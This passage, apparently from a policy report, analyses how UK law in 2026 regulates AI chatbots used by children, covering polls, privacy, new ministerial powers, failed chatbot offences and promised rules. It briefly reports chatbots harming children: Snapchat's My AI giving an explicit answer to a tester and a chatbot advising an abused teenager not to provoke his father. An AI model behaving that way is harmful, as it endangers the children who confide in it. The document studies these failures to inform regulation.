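The foundation also says the public is on its side. In a survey of 2,048 adults that Savanta ran for it in January 2026, 73% supported new legislation to strengthen regulation and better protect children, compared with 66% for a ban in a poll for the *Mirror*. A seven-point gap between separate polls means little, especially since better protection for children is hard to oppose. A poll by Public First is more useful because respondents had to choose between options, and 53% preferred compulsory child-safe versions of apps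 while 39% preferred a ban. But 64% also said they supported a ban, so the public would probably accept either. The foundation cites no poll on its conditional ban for chatbots. It found that 85% of adults worry about chatbots giving children harmful mental health advice, but this does not show which remedy those adults would accept.

### Privacy, lost help and cost

Age checks affect adults too, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone. Jack Coulson of the privacy group Big Brother Watch (2026) said the government was imposing "digital ID checkpoints for the internet". He was talking about the social media ban, but the objection applies at least as strongly to chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post. Internet Matters wants checks that preserve privacy and suggests that ministers consider running them on the user's device. In her *June progress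 statement* (2026), Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, asked Ofcom to prioritise data privacy and to try not to exclude people without a passport or driving licence. A check that showed the company only that a user was over 16 would solve much of the privacy problem.

It would not deal with the foundation's demand that companies keep children's conversations. The foundation says police and coroners need the record if a child dies, and it criticises Meta for introducing an "Incognito mode" that would leave none. That is a serious reason, but the archive would also hold the private conversations of every other child who used the service. The foundation does not say how long companies should keep the conversations or who could read them.

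The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, has a different objection to age limits. It opposes making them the main protection against harmful features, including chatbots, because the risk does not stop at 16. A design rule that also protected 17-year-olds would avoid this problem.

Restrictions could also take away help that some children use. The Molly Rose Foundation itself makes this argument about social media, where it fears that a child who loses a fairly safe source of support may end up sooner on a forum that encourages suicide. The same could happen to a child whose chatbot will no longer discuss self-harm. The foundation proposes to address this through the walled garden, with its exception for therapeutic uses and its referrals to human help. But if companies decide that building such versions for British under-16s is not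 worth the expense, the conditional ban becomes an ordinary one. Internet Matters' proposals carry less of this risk because children could still use general chatbots, but that would also leave them more exposed if the safeguards failed.

Rules about content are hard to apply to text that does not exist until a child asks for it. A social media company can delete a harmful post, but removing one bad chatbot reply does not prevent the next. A chatbot may also respond inconsistently to the same request, as My AI did in Internet Matters' tests when it granted a request on one occasion and at first refused it on another. This is a good argument for the charities' emphasis on design and testing. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a chatbot claims to be human or pleads with a child to stay. "Unhealthy attachment" is much harder to test for, and the foundation offers no measure of it. A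 general duty of care is also hard to pin down, since a company may not know what it requires until Ofcom or a court decides. Under the "clear and detailed" requirement that the foundation wants to abolish, companies at least know what they have to do.

Testing and age checks also cost money and delay products. Sherwood replies that some of the world's wealthiest companies can afford to build in safeguards from the start. The NSPCC adds that 78% of the public would choose safety checks on new generative AI products even if they caused delays. Sherwood's argument holds for Meta and Google, but a small companion app may be just as dangerous and much less able to pay. The Molly Rose Foundation would regulate such apps by risk, not size, which is right for children but would probably put some of the apps out of business.

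The foundation calls its plans "pro-growth", citing government modelling in which a 15% cut in online harm brings the country an economic return of £4 billion a year. The modelling does not show that the foundation's measures would achieve that cut, or what they would cost developers. The foundation also wants the law to make Ofcom put children's safety above the industry's growth, which suggests it expects the two to conflict at least sometimes.

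## What has the law changed, and what does it still leave out?

In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers two new powers over chatbots. By 8 December ministers had promised several rules but had not made any. The Online Safety Act still does not require companies to prevent their standalone chatbots from giving children legal but harmful advice.

### What moved ministers

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was voicing concern about chatbots in late 2025, but the government committed to legislate only after a scandal early in 2026. People had used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to edit pictures into sexualised images, causing a public outcry. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office each announced an investigation into X, but Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company that provides Grok, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*.

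On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the loophole for chatbots (Geo News, *What new AI rules has UK PM Keir Starmer announced*). The government said its plans would "close loopholes that put children at risk" (PC Gamer, *'No platform gets a free pass'*). In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers wrote that work with Ofcom had shown the Act to have "an uneven application to generative AI services".

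The charities deserve some of the credit. They had publicised the problem since autumn 2024, but more than a year of campaigning had not produced legislation, and the Grok scandal led to a promise of it within weeks. The resulting power also addresses the Grok scandal better than the charities' concerns, because it covers illegal content, such as fake intimate images, but not advice that is legal and still harms a child.

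The charities' influence is easier to see in later decisions about children's access to services. The government's July response to its consultation, *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026), used Internet Matters' figures on how children evade age checks. The government also decided not to ban children from using VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, and its response quoted the NSPCC's argument against a ban.

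### The two powers

Both Acts became law on 29 April 2026. Each lets a minister make regulations, rather than regulating chatbots directly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot normally amend them.

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. That section lets ministers amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from "illegal AI-generated content", or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the "priority offences" that the Act lists. An AI service is any internet service "capable (or part of which is capable) of generating AI-generated content", which includes standalone chatbots and assistants inside social networks. Regulations could apply the illegal content duties to their providers and let Ofcom fine them, even if they are based abroad.

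Ministers could also use section 216A to settle whose state of mind counts when a chatbot's reply might be a crime, because they can now rewrite any provision that mentions "an automated tool or a bot". This matters for suicide and self-harm because intentionally encouraging either can be a crime. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) lists new offences on serious self-harm in the same Act. If ministers deal with intention properly, some of the worst replies a chatbot can give a child would count as illegal content. Otherwise, a company could argue that a reply was legal because nobody intended it.

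Section 216A's list of duties that ministers can impose does not include the children's safety duties. Ministers may redefine a "user-to-user service" to include AI services, which might also apply the children's duties to them. But a company could reasonably object that ministers had used a power over illegal content to regulate something else.

Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 has a wider reach. It adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, letting ministers require providers to prevent or restrict children's access to "specified internet services" or to "specified functionalities or other features". Ministers may use this power only to protect children from a risk of harm, "including harm presented by content". It covers harm that involves no crime, and services other than user-to-user and search services. Ministers could bar children from a companion app, limit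 their daily time on it or make the company switch off one feature.

This power covers access and does not by itself make a company assess what its chatbot might tell the children who are allowed to use it. But the regulations can contain exceptions, so a minister could bar under-16s from chatbots and exempt any chatbot that meets safety conditions. That is close to the Molly Rose Foundation's conditional ban. The foundation wants a new Act for its wider programme, but ministers could probably introduce much of the conditional ban without one.

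Section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act partly meets another of the foundation's demands. When a child aged 5 to 17 dies, the coroner will usually have to tell Ofcom within five working days, so that Ofcom can order companies to keep information about the child's internet use. Such orders would intrude on far fewer children than an archive of every child's conversations, but they can only preserve what a company still holds. The coroner's duty did not take effect when the Act became law.

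### Did Parliament make it a crime to supply a harmful chatbot?

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does not create an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that it does, but another firm, Winston Taylor, correctly leaves the offence out of its list of the Act's provisions.

The confusion probably comes from the bill's passage through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's safety online, proposed chatbot offences. On 18 March the Lords backed these offences, which would carry up to five years in prison, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*. They also approved the government's own power that day, by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing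 Bill* (2026).

The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments on 14 April. The minister Sarah Jones instead offered a report by the end of the year on the government's progress, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) records. Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 115 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's record of the division.

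Jones's offer is now law, as section 249. Ministers must report by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards regulations under section 216A, unless they have laid draft regulations before then. The Act sets no deadline for the regulations themselves.

Some AI offences survived. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that individuals and companies can now commit a crime by making or supplying tools for generating child abuse images or fake intimate images. These offences would not apply to a company just because its chatbot gave a child dangerous advice. Osborne Clarke's lawyers conclude that the Act "only lays the groundwork" on chatbots.

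Ministers had a reasonable case against Kidron's wording. One amendment in her set, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot "which produces content" promoting terrorism or real-world violence. It did not require the supplier to have intended this or known about it. Read literally, it could have made a careful company guilty of an offence because a determined user had once tricked its chatbot into producing such content.

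Kidron's criticisms of the government's alternative were stronger. She objected that the power did not define a chatbot. The broad term "AI service" prevents a company from avoiding regulation by arguing that its product is not a chatbot. But officials had told her that they meant to narrow the scope later and could not guarantee that generative AI or search would be covered. Section 216A also lets ministers exempt whole kinds of service, so the Act does not settle which chatbots will have duties.

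Kidron was also right that the power explicitly covers only "illegal" harms. Her complaint that Parliament would have no oversight was overstated, since either House can reject the regulations. Ministers can extend Ofcom's enforcement powers to AI services, but this does little for a parent whose child is in trouble now, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and, as Kidron pointed out, the police cannot pursue a chatbot as a perpetrator. She told the Lords that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments. In a later debate in April, she called the promised report "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament's record.

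### What ministers have promised since

The first decisions about chatbots, on 15 June, concerned sexual interaction. According to the UK government's June progress statement, chatbots would have to keep under-18s away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" and use effective age checks. Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed* describes a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and others with similar functions.

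According to CMS, critics said this could miss general companion apps, even though children may become dependent on them or turn characters they have created into intimate partners. The words "specifically designed" are also a weakness, because Snapchat's My AI was not designed for sexual conversation but gave an explicit answer to Internet Matters' tester. In July the government used wider wording that would stop general chatbots from offering children features that "enable" sexually explicit content or role-play. The regulations will need to keep that wording to cover cases like My AI.

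The July response added mandatory breaks for all under-18s. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help decide how long and how frequent they should be. Of those who answered the full version of the consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. This figure shows that ministers had heard the concern, but it does not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond.

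Breaks might reduce the time a child spends with a chatbot, but they do not change how it behaves when the child returns. If the chatbot still has access to the earlier conversation, a pause may do nothing to restore safeguards that have weakened over hundreds of messages. The Molly Rose Foundation wanted human-like characteristics removed from chatbots for under-16s. The government noted instead that a human persona can be useful in supervised settings, for example when a child practises a foreign language. That use does not justify allowing an unsupervised companion app to give a 12-year-old an artificial friend.

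The government promised to work with regulators on harmful mental health advice and to consider "all options", including banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards are not enough. The medicines regulator can already act on a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, if the product falls within its remit and poses a risk to public health. A general chatbot that makes no such claim could easily fall outside that remit, even if a child uses it as a therapist.

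Lisa Nandy, Kendall's successor on online safety, focused on nude images in her statement of 8 September, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026). She promised legislation to make large technology companies build protections into children's devices, and said that apps used by children would have to block nudity.

Her department kept the plans for chatbots. The June version of the government's public guidance, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Fact sheet* (2026), had 11 questions, none of them on chatbots. By 18 September the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's version had 16, and the last three covered protection from chatbots, whether children would be banned from them and how the breaks would work. In November MPs and peers called for safety testing, which the Molly Rose Foundation had also demanded.

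On 7 December the government announced that under-16s would lose access to social media accounts from 26 May 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the restriction covers platforms that show people content from other users and have an infinite feed or certain other persuasive features. A standalone chatbot doesn't show people content from other users, so it falls outside this rule for the same reason it falls outside the original Act. Under-16s should lose access to chatbots built into the restricted platforms, such as My AI, but will still be able to use standalone ones. If the foundation is right that a ban will push children towards other services, some could turn to standalone chatbots.

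In the announcement, the government also promised three further sets of measures by May 2027, none of them about chatbots. One would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers on every service that offers them, unless the company convinces the government that it manages the risks safely. Ministers have accepted the principle of a conditional ban for livestreaming but have not applied it to companion apps.

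| Rule | Position on 8 December 2026 | Date promised |
|---|---|---|
| Existing duties for chatbots that count as user-to-user or search services | In force | Already applies |
| Illegal content duties for all chatbots | Ministers have the power but have not used it | Progress report or draft regulations by 31 December 2026; no date for the duties to start |
| No sexualised chatbots or sexual role-play features for under-18s | Promised in June | Regulations by July 2027 |
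| Mandatory breaks for under-18s | Promised in July | Regulations by July 2027 |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Options under consideration | None |

The July 2027 date comes from the July response, in which Kendall promised further regulations within a year, but it is not a legal deadline. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act sets a timetable only for the "first regulations" under section 214A, and ministers can meet it with the social media rules alone.

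The charities' reactions to the June package were mostly about social media, although the NSPCC asked for accountability for AI chatbots too. The NSPCC is also a partner in Keep SMART on AI, a scheme to send schools resources on using AI safely, which is part of the government's softer approach. The government has said it will work with such organisations.

### The standalone chatbot again

In Sherwood's article, a chatbot advised a 16-year-old whose father was violent not to provoke him. If the chatbot was standalone, the Online Safety Act gives its provider no more responsibility for that answer now than it did in 2025. Regulations under section 216A would be unlikely to help, because the advice was almost certainly legal. The promised ban on sexual features would not cover it, and a mandatory break would only interrupt the conversation.

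Section 214A is the one new power that could make a difference. Ministers could use it to keep children off chatbots that give dangerous advice or whose makers have not tested for it. So far they have said only that they will consider doing this for mental health advice, which may not cover questions about a violent parent.

The government plays down the gap by saying that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most often. That is plausible on Ofcom's reading, but on Rei-Anderson's narrower one, the companies behind many of those chatbots have no effective duty over what the chatbots say. Section 216A would let ministers remove the doubt for illegal content, but the doubt would remain for legal but harmful content.

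### Would full coverage be enough?

The Act has covered social media from the start, so the law's effect can be tested there. Before Ofcom's children's codes took effect in July 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation found that 37% of teenagers had seen high-risk content on social media in a single week. In a survey afterwards, the figure was 34%.

The fall may be due to chance, which could produce a gap of around three percentage points if each survey covered about 1,900 teenagers. Even if the fall is real, the surveys cannot show that the codes caused it, because no comparable group of teenagers went without them. Nor can the surveys rule out that exposure would have risen without the codes. Still, about a third of teenagers were seeing this material in a week on services that already had a legal duty to protect them from it, so the foundation can fairly conclude that the codes had not solved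 the problem.

The result cannot be applied directly to chatbots. A social media company has to find harmful posts among billions written by other people, and its algorithms may spread them before anyone notices. A chatbot company trains the model that writes the replies, or chooses whose model to use, and can test it before release. The same duties might therefore achieve more with chatbots if Ofcom required that testing and checked the results, but they might achieve less because private conversations leave no public posts for researchers or parents to find.

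Much will depend on enforcement. The government says Ofcom will get an extra £20 million next year, funded by industry fees, but from May Ofcom will also have to police the new age limit on social media.
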